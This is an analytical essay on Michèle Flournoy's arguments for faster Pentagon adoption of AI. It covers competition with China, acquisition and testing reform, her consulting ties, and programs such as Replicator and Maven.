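# Michèle Flournoy on military AI: competition with China, Pentagon adoption and testing

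## Flournoy's career, her texts on military AI and her business interests

Michèle Flournoy is an American defense policy specialist. She was Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the chief policy adviser to the head of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), from February 2009 to February 2012. She holds that the Pentagon should move AI faster from prototypes into regular, large-scale use, and that it can do this only if it tests AI well enough for troops, Congress and the public to trust it. She makes both arguments in her *Foreign Affairs* essay *AI Is Already at War* (2023), where she urged the Pentagon to "accelerate—not slow—its adoption of responsible AI". "Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's term for AI that its people build and use under its ethical principles, test for safety and keep subject to human judgment.

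She has moved between government, think tanks and business. After two strategy posts at the Pentagon in the mid-1990s, she co-founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in January 2007. She was its president until 2009, returned as chief executive in 2014 and now chairs it. In 2017 she co-founded WestExec Advisors, a consultancy whose clients include technology and defense companies, and she is still its managing partner. She also sits on the board of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, according to her biography in Osher at Dartmouth's public lecture notice, *Is AI Leading Us Toward a More Dangerous World Disorder?* (2026).

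The Under Secretary for Policy works on strategy, war plans and relations with other countries, while other officials buy and test weapons. Flournoy's close knowledge of how technology companies fare at the Pentagon probably comes more from her consulting than from her time in office. Her consulting also led to the complaint that she has a stake in what she recommends.

### Her texts on military AI

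Flournoy first made the argument to Congress, as part of broader testimony in which AI was one of many topics. On 29 October 2019 she testified to the Future of Defense Task Force, a group within the House Armed Services Committee. Her statement, *Recharging the National Security Innovation Base to Meet Emerging Threats* (Flournoy, 2019), proposed six areas of reform to keep the US military ahead of China and Russia, from faster purchasing to better-protected overseas bases. *DOD's Role in the Competition with China* (Flournoy, 2020), her statement to the full committee on 15 January 2020, repeated whole passages of the earlier one but focused on the Pentagon's role in competition with China.

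Flournoy submitted her testimony of 1 March 2022 to the Senate Armed Services Committee in writing because travel kept her from attending. In *Testimony of Michèle A. Flournoy for the Senate Armed Services Committee*, written for a hearing held days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Flournoy (2022) surveyed US defense strategy as a whole and asked senators to push the Pentagon to change faster. She mentioned AI once, in a list with 5G, synthetic biology and hypersonics. The three statements to Congress are therefore good evidence of her views on China and Pentagon purchasing, but they contain little on AI itself and almost nothing on how it might fail.

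WestExec released the report *Building Trust Through Testing* on 5 October 2020. Flournoy wrote it with Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA who soon afterwards became President Biden's director of national intelligence, and Gabrielle Chefitz, a senior associate at WestExec. They addressed it to the Pentagon and to Congress, which funds the Pentagon. They wanted to adapt military testing to machine learning so that commanders would trust the systems and field them sooner. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, hosted a discussion of the report at which, according to CSET, Flournoy called the Pentagon's established testing system poorly suited to the intricacies of AI.

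The Foreign Affairs essay, her fullest statement on the subject, followed on 24 October 2023. She wrote it for officials and general readers of foreign policy, partly to answer researchers who had called for a pause in AI development. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, posted the full text on his Senate website. That autumn he was holding the AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings with outside experts. The posted copy was probably her statement for the forum on national security, although it does not mention the forum.

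She has since continued to speak about military AI. In the spring of 2026 she discussed AI warfare, Taiwan, NATO and the conflict with Iran on the Chicago Council on Global Affairs podcast *Is the US Entering a New Era of Global Power?* On 5 August 2026 she gave a lecture titled "Is AI Leading Us Toward a More Dangerous World Disorder?" in New Hampshire for Osher at Dartmouth, an adult-education program at Dartmouth College. The program's page for the series, *Summer Lecture Series 2026* (2026), links to a video recording but has no transcript.

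The notice for the lecture contains only questions, so it doesn't show how Flournoy would answer them. Most of them match the essay: how AI will change deterrence, which norms should limit its use, and how to get other countries to accept those norms. One question, how to train a generation of officers to ensure human accountability for what AI does on the battlefield, goes somewhat further. In 2023 Flournoy had asked the service academies only to teach the basics of AI. If the wording is hers, she may now give more weight to the people who command these systems, though one line in a lecture notice is weak evidence for that.

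### How the Pentagon buys and tests equipment

Flournoy proposes fixes to the Pentagon's usual process for buying equipment. In that process, one of the armed services decides it needs a new ship, missile or radio, spends years writing detailed requirements, and then asks for money. If the Pentagon's leaders agree, the purchase becomes a program of record, with its own approved line in the multi-year budget. Congress approves the money each year, and officials cannot freely move it to another program when something better comes along. Companies compete for the contract, and the winner builds to the written requirements.

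The Pentagon's budget routine suits aircraft carriers, which take many years to build and last for decades, but it suits software badly. Several Pentagon offices can pay a small company for a prototype within months, but a prototype contract doesn't guarantee later funding, and officials draw up each budget well over a year before the money arrives. A company can therefore succeed in its trial and then wait, unpaid, for money from a later budget, a gap that people in the business call the valley of death.

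In developmental testing, engineers check whether a product meets its specification while the design can still change. Then, in operational testing, ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions to show whether it works for the people who will fight with it. Large-scale production and fielding come afterwards. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, described the software version of this sequence in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Unlike AI, he said, older command software came in "blocks" every couple of years, which left time for every stage.

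Developers may retrain a machine-learning model many times between two such blocks, and its behavior depends on the data it meets as well as on its code. A pass by one version on one test range is therefore weak evidence of how a later version will perform elsewhere. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, recommended moving away from tests tied to a purchase and towards continuous testing that extends into training and operations. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, found that the Pentagon considers modernized testing crucial to getting equipment to troops faster. Flournoy's view that better testing is a way to gain speed is thus a common one.

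The military services that want a weapon have a motive to report that it works. According to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, Congress created a separate office for operational testing in 1983, over the objections of Pentagon leaders and the defense industry, because members of both parties believed the services were compromising tests and hiding poor results. Officials and companies have tried more than once since then to weaken or abolish the office.

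### Business interests

The suspicion behind the 1983 law, that people with a stake in a product are poor judges of it, applies to Flournoy too. She opens the 2023 essay with a drill in which a special operations team threw a small AI-piloted drone through a window and watched on a tablet as it searched the building room by room. (She dates the drill to 2002, which cannot be right because Shield AI, the company that designed the drone, did not exist until 2015. The year may be a misprint for 2022.) She notes in passing that she was an adviser to Shield AI. She also credits software from Rhombus Power with helping US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, to warn of missile movements that had often escaped detection. She discloses that she was an adviser to Rhombus Power when she wrote the essay.

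Those two disclosures are incomplete. Jonathan Guyer, who investigated WestExec for The American Prospect in the summer of 2020, reported that Booz Allen Hamilton had paid Flournoy $192,474 in cash and equity in 2019 for serving on its board, and that the company had signed 61 contracts with the Pentagon since she joined in October 2018. She was also a senior adviser to SparkCognition Government Systems, a company set up to sell AI to government agencies. WestExec offered to help new companies through the bureaucracy of winning Pentagon contracts, and it refused to give Guyer a list of its clients. Flournoy had been open about the kind of firm it was, telling The Intercept (2020) to think of the consultancies of Henry Kissinger and Madeleine Albright, "but my generation".

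Guyer mentioned a WestExec client, without naming it, whose drones could scan the inside of a building almost instantly. In November 2020 the New York Times named Shield AI as a WestExec client. The company had recently signed a $7.2 million contract with the Air Force, according to the summary of the Times report in Just Security's *Early Edition* (2020). The Times also described close ties between WestExec and Pine Island Capital Partners, an investment firm that Flournoy had joined and that had just raised $218 million to invest in military and aerospace companies. The newspaper called these links the incoming Biden administration's "first test of transparency and ethics" (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2020). They drew attention partly because Flournoy was then a leading candidate for Secretary of Defense, a post that Biden gave to Lloyd Austin, another former Pine Island partner.

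In her October 2019 testimony to the House task force, Flournoy also recommended, as a cheap and valuable step, AI systems that combine unclassified data to identify and track ships at sea, which the United States could share with its allies. Guyer later confirmed that WestExec's clients included Windward, an Israeli AI company that tracks ships in real time. Flournoy named no company in her testimony, and Guyer does not say when Windward became a client, so the two may be unrelated. Sharing ship tracking with allies that have small navies also makes sense. Still, the task force's members would have wanted to know if a witness's firm was working for a company that sold such systems, and the title page of her statement identifies her only as a former Under Secretary.

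Flournoy and her colleagues answered some of the criticism. Guyer asked about her argument against a complete ban on arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which two people present thought would suit the missile maker Raytheon. She replied that she argues for what she believes will serve the United States and speaks only for herself. She said WestExec was careful about which work it accepted from defense firms. A member of staff said the firm does not lobby, because it tells clients whom to talk to but does not introduce them or go with them. These answers address her motives and the legal line between advice and lobbying, but they leave out which companies were paying, which an outsider would need to know to judge a particular recommendation. By July 2021, when Guyer and Grim returned to the subject in an article that The American Prospect and The Intercept published together, more than 15 WestExec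 consultants had taken posts in the Biden administration. WestExec did not answer the reporters' questions.

Some of her proposals could work against her business interests. In the essay she asks the Pentagon to make AI vendors reveal where their training data comes from and to consider imposing safeguards on how they develop their models, which would cost those vendors money. A consultancy that guides companies through a difficult purchasing system would presumably also lose some business if Congress simplified it. Open Philanthropy, which does not sell weapons, seems to have funded her work on testing. Its *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* records a $540,000 contract, awarded in February 2020 under the foundation's program on risks from advanced AI, for a report on how the Pentagon tests deep learning. The entry does not give the report's title, but the subject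 and date fit *Building Trust Through Testing*.

All this is a reason to check Flournoy's claims, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. The two product examples in the essay rest largely on her word, because she gives no test results for the Shield AI drone or the Rhombus Power software, and the Pentagon is unlikely to publish any for a nuclear warning system. Her claims about slow purchasing, unsuitable tests and Chinese military plans are easier to check, because auditors, advisory boards and scholars who have never worked for WestExec have studied the same questions.

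## Her case for speed: the military competition with China

Flournoy's case for adopting AI quickly is mostly a case about China. In the 2023 essay Flournoy reasoned roughly as follows:

- The first military to build AI into its everyday operations will gain an advantage that keeps growing.
- China is trying to be that military, and its government can make civilian companies and researchers help.
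- A pause in American AI development is impossible, and it would be a mistake even if it were possible.
- The Pentagon must therefore adopt AI faster, with safeguards.

### How the argument developed

In October 2019 Flournoy told the House task force that Chinese military doctrine now rested on the belief that whichever side makes and carries out battlefield decisions faster, preferably before its enemy can react, "will gain the strategic advantage". In her January 2020 testimony, this became "a decisive strategic advantage". Both times she attributed the belief to Chinese officers without citing a Chinese text. By 2023 she held much the same belief herself. She wrote that AI could let American commanders decide much faster than an enemy can respond, and that this might prove decisive.

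Flournoy thought neither country was likely to start a war on purpose, but she feared that Chinese leaders would underestimate American strength or resolve. She thought the risk was greatest in the ten years after 2019, because the Pentagon had announced the force it wanted but had not yet bought it. In March 2022 Flournoy (2022) told senators that the next five years would do much to determine whether the United States could deter China over the next 50. Those five years end in March 2027, but she offered no measure of success, so it will be hard to say then whether the Pentagon met her deadline.

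### The first adopter's advantage

Flournoy expects AI to help the first adopter in several ways. A trained model can find tanks or missile launchers in surveillance video in seconds or minutes, which frees analysts to work out what the images mean and lets commanders decide sooner. AI can also keep a force connected under attack. She expects China to open a war with "system destruction warfare", an attempt to cripple the networks that link American sensors, commanders and weapons, and she wants software that reroutes data when an enemy jams or destroys the usual path. Finally, AI lets one person direct a swarm of drones.

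These advantages are all plausible, but it is harder to see why they would grow exponentially, as Flournoy says they will when she calls AI progress in national security "another kind of Moore's law". Under the original Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip, which engineers can count, doubles every two years. Flournoy doesn't specify what would double or how long it would take. Exponential growth would need some kind of feedback loop. For example, units that use AI might collect data that improve the models, and better models might lead more units to use them. That may well happen, but she doesn't argue for it, and if a faster decision cycle doesn't keep improving, a rival can catch up.

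History gives her claim some support. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that a first mover keeps its lead longer when an innovation costs a lot and forces armed services to reorganize. AI only partly meets these conditions, because small drones and many models are cheap to copy, although reorganizing a military around them is hard. Flournoy places the advantage in "organizing, incorporating, and institutionalizing" AI, which makes her claim stronger than if it were about who invents the best model. Britain's navy, for instance, pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were making better use of it.

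Some analysts doubt that the United States can keep a lead. Paul Scharre (2026), who studies autonomous weapons at CNAS, the think tank Flournoy chairs, argues that drones and AI will not give Washington the long lead it had in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons, because smaller states and armed groups can afford them too. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, points out that rivals can query the publicly released models on which the Pentagon's systems depend and use the answers to build their own, without having to break into those systems.

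The war with Iran has been the largest test so far. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The United States may therefore already be the first adopter by Flournoy's standard. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), think the campaigns against Venezuela and Iran show an American advantage over a Chinese military whose AI is "untested". Scharre concluded nearly the opposite from Iran, that cheap drones and AI are reducing the advantage of stronger militaries. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz was still well below normal in late September, so faster targeting had not restored free passage. Iran is a much weaker opponent than China, though, and the war can't show how two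 militaries using AI would fare against each other.

### China's effort to be first

China's policy of civil-military fusion gives its armed forces access to civilian research and commercial technology. Flournoy described it to Congress as a duty to share any advance that has military uses, and in the essay as a system that lets the military draw on Chinese experts and companies whenever it likes. She adds that China steals Western technology, recruits Western scientists and was on course to produce nearly twice as many doctoral candidates in science and engineering as the United States by 2025. But she credits the United States with better universities, more investment capital and a more open society, and writes that few people, if any, would trade its position for China's.

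Her account of civil-military fusion probably makes it sound more orderly than it is. In a 2021 CNAS report, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that the policy was more an ambition than a finished system and that American officials often overstated it. There is still evidence of real cooperation. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026, and that the Chinese military has used the AI company DeepSeek to modernize its health care. The United States has also moved closer to its own commercial developers. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), US Central Command used Claude, a model made by the private company Anthropic, through a Palantir system in the Iran war. In 2020 Flournoy had asked for an American answer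 to civil-military fusion that would be effective "though undoubtedly different", and this military use of commercial AI looks like part of one.

China is clearly trying to get ahead in AI. A 2026 US threat assessment, cited by The Cipher Brief, describes a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. How close China has come is much less certain. At a May hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator spoke of China "rapidly closing the gap" in AI. Senator Mike Rounds said in early December that over the past year China had built AI into the networks that guide its long-range weapons much faster than expected (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*). Rounds sits on the Intelligence Committee and may know more than he can say in public, but politicians who want a bigger or faster American program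 also have a reason to stress the threat. The best Chinese models with public weights are some months behind the best American models, but this is weak evidence about military software, which neither country publishes.

Flournoy is more careful about ethics, writing only that China "may not be bound by the same ethical constraints", especially on fully autonomous weapons. China's official line is no looser than the American one. Its military newspaper has insisted for years that AI cannot replace commanders, according to *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026). Lim doubts that the military can keep this promise under Xi Jinping. Outsiders have little way of checking, so Flournoy's caution seems about right.

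### Her rejection of a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Flournoy replies, without naming the letter, that nobody can stop American AI progress, because the mathematics is available everywhere, the skills have spread widely, and researchers are motivated by both curiosity and profit.

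That would be a good reply to someone who wanted to stop all AI research, but the letter's signatories wanted to stop only the largest training runs. Besides mathematics and skill, those runs need huge numbers of advanced chips, and only a few companies have enough of them. American export controls rely on this scarcity. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under license was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese chips were probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department had also moved to restrict Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers. If Washington can ration chips for China, it could presumably also limit what a handful of American companies do with theirs. A pause may be politically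 unlikely, but Flournoy's reasons don't show that it is impossible.

Her other claim, that a pause would be a mistake, is more persuasive. If only American laboratories stopped, Chinese ones would catch up, and the American lead is only months, so even a short pause could use up much of it. This argument doesn't apply to a pause that both countries observe, which she doesn't discuss. It also has less to do with the Pentagon than she suggests. By her own account, the United States leads in research but is slow at adoption because of budget rules and a shortage of technical staff. She could have accepted the letter's proposed pause in training bigger models and still urged the Pentagon to adopt existing ones faster, since forecasting aircraft repairs or finding tanks in video doesn't require the newest models.

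### The Taiwan case

Flournoy describes in detail what AI would do in only one conflict, a war over Taiwan. China would be fighting near home and could easily mass its forces, while American units would come from far away in much smaller numbers. She expects Chinese missiles, jamming and cyberattacks to hit American bases and supply lines from the start. She proposes surrounding American warships and aircraft with large numbers of cheap unmanned craft, each group under one human operator. A fighter pilot could use a swarm to confuse or overwhelm Chinese radar and air defenses, and a submarine commander could send undersea vehicles to scout defended waters or look for mines. Chinese forces would have far more targets to find and shoot at. Flournoy claims only that this would "compensate somewhat" for the distance.

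In 2019 and 2020, Flournoy asked what would let American forces make a believable threat to sink 300 ships in three days, counting merchant ships as well as warships and submarines. If China's leaders believed that threat, they would have to decide whether an attack was worth risking their whole fleet. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has since described a similar plan. He wants to fill the area with unmanned systems so that China would lose too much by attacking the first island chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, according to GovCIO's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*.

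But distance is a problem for drones too. Cheap ones tend to have short ranges, so someone has to carry them across the Pacific or store them nearby before the fighting starts. China has the world's largest drone industry and could launch swarms of its own. Swarms may also be of little use in a crisis over Taiwan. *The Real Threat to Taiwan* (Freymann, 2026) describes a crisis that begins with Chinese coast guard ships making "routine customs inspections" of merchant ships. American commanders could hardly use armed drones against an inspection without firing the first shot. Flournoy's Taiwan case is about the worst outcome, though in 2019 she told the task force that this kind of pressure was more likely in the near term than open war.

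Analysts also disagree about whether the United States should plan to defeat an invasion of Taiwan at all. In a 2022 policy brief for Brookings, Melanie Sisson argued that American interests in Taiwan do not justify a strategy whose failure would immediately mean war with a nuclear power. She preferred to threaten China with punishment, which would leave a president free to decide later whether to fight. Flournoy wants the ability both to defeat an invasion and to punish China for it. Cheap drones might lower the price of her approach, but they would not remove the nuclear risk that worries Sisson.

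Flournoy would also use AI to predict what China might do. She suggests that intelligence agencies train a language model on the writings and speeches of Chinese leaders, together with secret reports about them, and ask it when Xi would use force against Taiwan. She wants the model to cite its sources and make no invented claims. Even then, analysts would have very few past decisions of this kind to check its answers against.

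### The arms-race objection

Scharre has made the best-known objection to this kind of competition. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), he predicted that the race for autonomous weapons will probably end in "war executed at machine speed and beyond human control". He thinks that a complete ban may be unrealistic but that governments could still agree on practical limits. Osher at Dartmouth listed his book *Army of None* as the suggested reading for Flournoy's August 2026 lecture, which suggests that the organizers, and perhaps Flournoy herself, take him seriously.

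Others object to the cost or the aim. Adam Smith, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, opened the 2020 hearing at which Flournoy testified by asking whether the country could afford an arms race with Russia and China while also containing Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups (House Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense's Role in Competing with China*, 2020). *The China conundrum* (2020), from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, criticized Flournoy's essay that year on preventing war in Asia and argued that what she called deterrence was really dominance.

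Flournoy writes that rogue AI systems could kill American troops or civilians. She calls the risks of racing ahead without precautions unacceptable, but says the same about the risks of slowing down. To make speed safer, she would rely on better testing and on the Pentagon's ethical principles and rules on autonomous weapons.

This is a good answer to people who fear careless work, but it doesn't quite answer Scharre's point, because careful militaries could also end up where he predicts. If the faster side wins, as Flournoy believes, commanders on both sides have a reason to drop human checks, since each check takes time that the enemy may not be taking. Some of her examples avoid this problem. Software that searches thousands of hours of video saves time before the decision, and a person can still take an hour to make it. Drone swarms are harder, because one operator cannot think about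 each of a hundred drones. As a rule of thumb, Paparo has suggested relying more on machines the more defensive the task is, and keeping people in charge of attacks. Except on nuclear weapons, Flournoy's essay has no comparable rule for what may happen at machine speed and what must wait for a human.

### Talks, norms and penalties

Flournoy has long paired competition with diplomacy. At the 2020 hearing she urged the Pentagon to be "much more active in setting norms and standards for emerging technologies". Later that year, in a passage quoted in The Glittering Eye's blog post *Just Say "No"*, she called for regular high-level talks with Beijing, partly because deterrence depends on each side communicating its interests and intentions clearly. In 2023 she applied this to AI. Her model is the Cold War, when Washington found ways to discuss nuclear arms with the Soviet Union. The comparison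 is limited because satellites could count missile silos but can't show whether a person approved a strike or which software a drone is running. Talks can still be useful without such verification. Stokes and Remler give the example of an autonomous drone ship that collides with another country's vessel, where both governments would need to know quickly whether it was an accident.

She also wants shared rules, and she calls UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 countries approved, "an important foundation". It is a weak foundation for military rules because it isn't binding and defense is not among the eleven policy areas it covers, although one sentence does say that, as a rule, people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, and the Trump administration has announced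 that the country will leave again at the end of 2026. Flournoy could have pointed to the declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, which deals directly with armed forces and which, according to Stokes and Remler, 54 other countries now support.

She thinks countries that agree on rules should threaten violators with sanctions, expulsion from international forums and legal action. States that cause harm could face retaliation, including military action in extreme cases. She cites the American indictment of five Chinese hackers in 2014 as a precedent. None of them has stood trial in the United States, and Stokes and Remler describe China's record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal as poor. Indictments are easy to issue but probably just as easy to ignore. Military action would hurt the violator, but it could start the war that the rules are supposed to prevent. She doesn't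 explain how governments would prove a violation.

The talks have made some progress since she wrote. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024). Stokes (2025) proposed extending that pledge to other nuclear powers and noted that France and Britain had made similar statements. Xi raised AI with Donald Trump in October 2025, but no further talks had followed by May 2026. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Neither government seems to have published an account of the November dialogue.

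Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Bessent's second description of the agreement is weaker than his first. If the agreement covers only major operations, a general could order a campaign personally and leave the choice of each target to software.

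## What slows the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and her remedies

In the 2023 essay, Flournoy gives several reasons the Pentagon adopts AI slowly even though the United States leads in research. Officials cannot freely move money between programs. Most of the Pentagon's buyers learned their job by buying submarines, missiles and jets, which meant holding contractors to a fixed specification, cost and schedule. Few employees know enough about AI to test models or choose between them, and the Pentagon is still building the data and computing systems that large models need.

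Flournoy also blames the Pentagon's culture. In 2022 she told senators that its staff learn to avoid mistakes and stick to familiar methods, and that their leaders usually move on after two or three years, too soon to change those habits. She credited the Pentagon with finding and prototyping new technology faster than before, but complained that few successful prototypes went any further.

### The valley of death and bridge funding

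In her 2019 testimony, Flournoy explained the valley of death with an example. An AI company wins a prototype competition in fiscal year 2019. The Army decides to buy the product at scale and puts the money in its budget request for fiscal year 2021, which begins in October 2020. The company must pay its engineers throughout fiscal year 2020 with no income from the Army.

At the hearing, she described a company in this position that made AI-enabled quadcopters, had won one prototype contest after another, and needed $10 million to $20 million to survive until 2021 (House Armed Services Committee, *Theories of Victory*, 2020). She didn't name it, but the description fits Shield AI, later reported to be a client of her firm. She also said most venture capitalists were telling their companies to stay out of national security because the returns were too uncertain.

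Her remedy is bridge funding, which would pay the company to keep developing its product during the missing year. In 2019 she wanted each armed service to have a bridge fund that companies would compete for. In 2023 she wanted Congress to give bridge funding to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon had created to drive AI adoption.

Some of the money would go to products that never become programs of record. If a fund gave ten companies $15 million each and three won long-term contracts, it would have spent $50 million per success. That may be a fair price. Jim Talent, a former senator who testified beside Flournoy, said that if all of the Pentagon's experiments succeeded, it was probably not experimenting enough. A worse risk is that the fund keeps well-connected companies with poor products in business. Competition prevents this only if the judges can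 tell good AI from bad, and Flournoy says the Pentagon has few people who can.

Bridge funding also can't make up for missing infrastructure. Flournoy told the task force that one of the services loved another AI company's product but canceled the project because it lacked the cloud and data systems to run the product at scale. She also thought companies needed a large customer more than they needed a government investor. She said a public commitment to spend $10 billion on AI over five years would do far more than a $10 million stake in one firm.

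Congress has since created something close to her 2019 proposal. The defense policy act for fiscal year 2022 set up a pilot program, APFIT, that helps small companies start producing equipment they have already developed. It began with $100 million and typically awards at least $10 million at a time, about what the quadcopter company needed.

### Money, buyers and technologists

Flournoy wants Congress to make budgets more flexible by letting officials move more money from failing AI projects to promising ones, with notice to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) sets out the objection that a related idea, money that isn't tied to a single year, could weaken Congress's constitutional control over spending. Being notified of a transfer also gives Congress much less control than voting on it. Congress might accept that for small software projects,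 but probably not for programs worth billions.

She proposes a separate career path for buyers, "the Green Berets of the acquisition force", with promotion for people who deliver commercial technology quickly. They would describe a problem and the standards any solution must meet, then let companies compete to solve it. Congress had already created faster kinds of contract by 2019, but she said most buyers weren't using them at scale, which is why training matters. She praised the Navy for giving its acquisition award to someone whose project had failed but who had learned from it. A buyer whose promotion depends on quick delivery has a reason to overlook poor test results, so this reform needs testers who answer to someone else. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told buyers to use the faster software process by default, which changes the rules much as she wanted but doesn't supply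 the trained specialists.

To ease the Pentagon's shortage of technical staff, Flournoy proposes a digital corps, modeled on the Army Medical Corps, that would organize and train the technologists it already has. She also proposes a digital service academy, which would offer a free degree in return for at least five years in government, and a digital reserve, in which tech workers could serve part-time. The reserve would be the quickest to set up, since a new academy would need years to produce its first graduates. Michael Waltz, then a congressman, told her in 2019 that the National Guard already had such people but couldn't tell him how many of its members worked in Silicon Valley. The Army tried a tiny version of the reserve in June 2025, when it made four technology executives, including some from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, part-time lieutenant colonels.

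She would also admit more skilled foreigners. In the 2023 lottery for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, the government selected 110,791 of 758,994 eligible registrations. President Trump moved policy the other way in September 2025 by imposing a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions. More visas would help the Pentagon mostly through its suppliers, because foreign citizens can rarely get a security clearance.

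She also proposes shared infrastructure: cloud services, common data standards, checked data sets, testing tools, and software interfaces that control who sees what at each level of secrecy. Developers could then build on one system instead of starting again for each customer, and the project that failed for lack of a cloud might have survived.

### The "knee in the curve"

Flournoy would pay for new technology partly by buying fewer ships, aircraft and tanks. For every major program, she wants the Pentagon to find the "knee in the curve", the point where buying one more adds less than spending the same money on keeping the existing ones safe and useful. In her example, the price of one more aircraft carrier might instead buy electric weapons to defend ships, drones for surveillance, refueling and jamming, and longer-range strike weapons.

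To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a navy has ten carriers, each with a 50 percent chance of surviving the first month of a war. On average, five would survive, and adding an eleventh carrier would raise that to five and a half. If spending the same money on defenses raised each ship's chances to 60 percent, an average of six would survive, so the defenses would be the better buy. The extra carrier would be the better buy only if the defenses raised each ship's chances to less than 55 percent.

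The calculation leaves out peacetime, when ten carriers can be in fewer places than eleven. It also depends on percentages that nobody knows, least of all for technology the Navy has hardly used. Flournoy described a catch-22 in which Congress wants a worked-out plan before it pays for experimental systems, but the services need some of those systems to work out the plan. She asked Congress to buy small numbers of the systems for trials.

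When Waltz asked which systems she would give up, Flournoy pointed to the Marine Corps commandant, who had said he would cut some traditional purchases. In her written follow-up, she named no program and argued that the services first had to work out how they would fight. That order is reasonable, but it let her avoid choosing what to cut, which is the hardest part because, as she told the task force, old programs have powerful defenders that their replacements lack.

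### Replicator's two-year promise

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap, expendable, autonomous craft within two years. Flournoy mentioned it in her essay as an example of what was coming. The program had much of what she recommends: support from senior leaders, commercial suppliers, and a request to move $300 million from other programs, followed by $200 million in new money for fiscal year 2024.

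By the deadline the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of drones, according to a former official cited by the Congressional Research Service. T.S. Allen, who had run the program's first phase until that summer, also spoke of hundreds delivered but suggested that there were "thousands more on contract", DefenseScoop (2025) reported. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) gives his verdict in its headline. That verdict seems generous, because the Pentagon had promised to field the drones, not just order them.

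Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) blames congressional criticism and the lack of a permanent home and steady funding, which fits Flournoy's diagnosis. But the Wall Street Journal, as summarized by DroneXL (2025), found that several of the chosen drones had repeatedly failed in tests, a problem that more flexible funding would not have fixed.

In late 2025 the Pentagon folded Replicator into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration asked for up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop (2026). All but $1 billion of that depended on a special budget bill that by September 2026 looked unlikely to pass. In Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026), the group's director, Lieutenant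 General Steven Marks, said he feared losing momentum if the group got nothing. He also said special forces troops were using six to eight kinds of drone, each needing different skills. He wanted to settle on one or two, which seems to strengthen Flournoy's case for common standards.

### Maven and the war with Iran

Targeting software spread much faster than drones. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance images. Its main product is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence and displays the results on a digital map. Palantir won a five-year, $480 million contract for the system in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Bloomberg Government's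 *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every regional command was using the system by March 2026. That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the system a program of record.

Flournoy treats becoming a program of record as the point at which a technology has crossed the valley of death. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET, told DefenseScoop that Maven would not have grown so fast if it had gained that status earlier, because it thrived on having very little structure. Probasco also saw a drawback, which was that the services had not organized formal training for it. Her point is a good one for young software, but the small firms Flournoy worries about often can't survive without their own budget line, as a large company like Palantir can.

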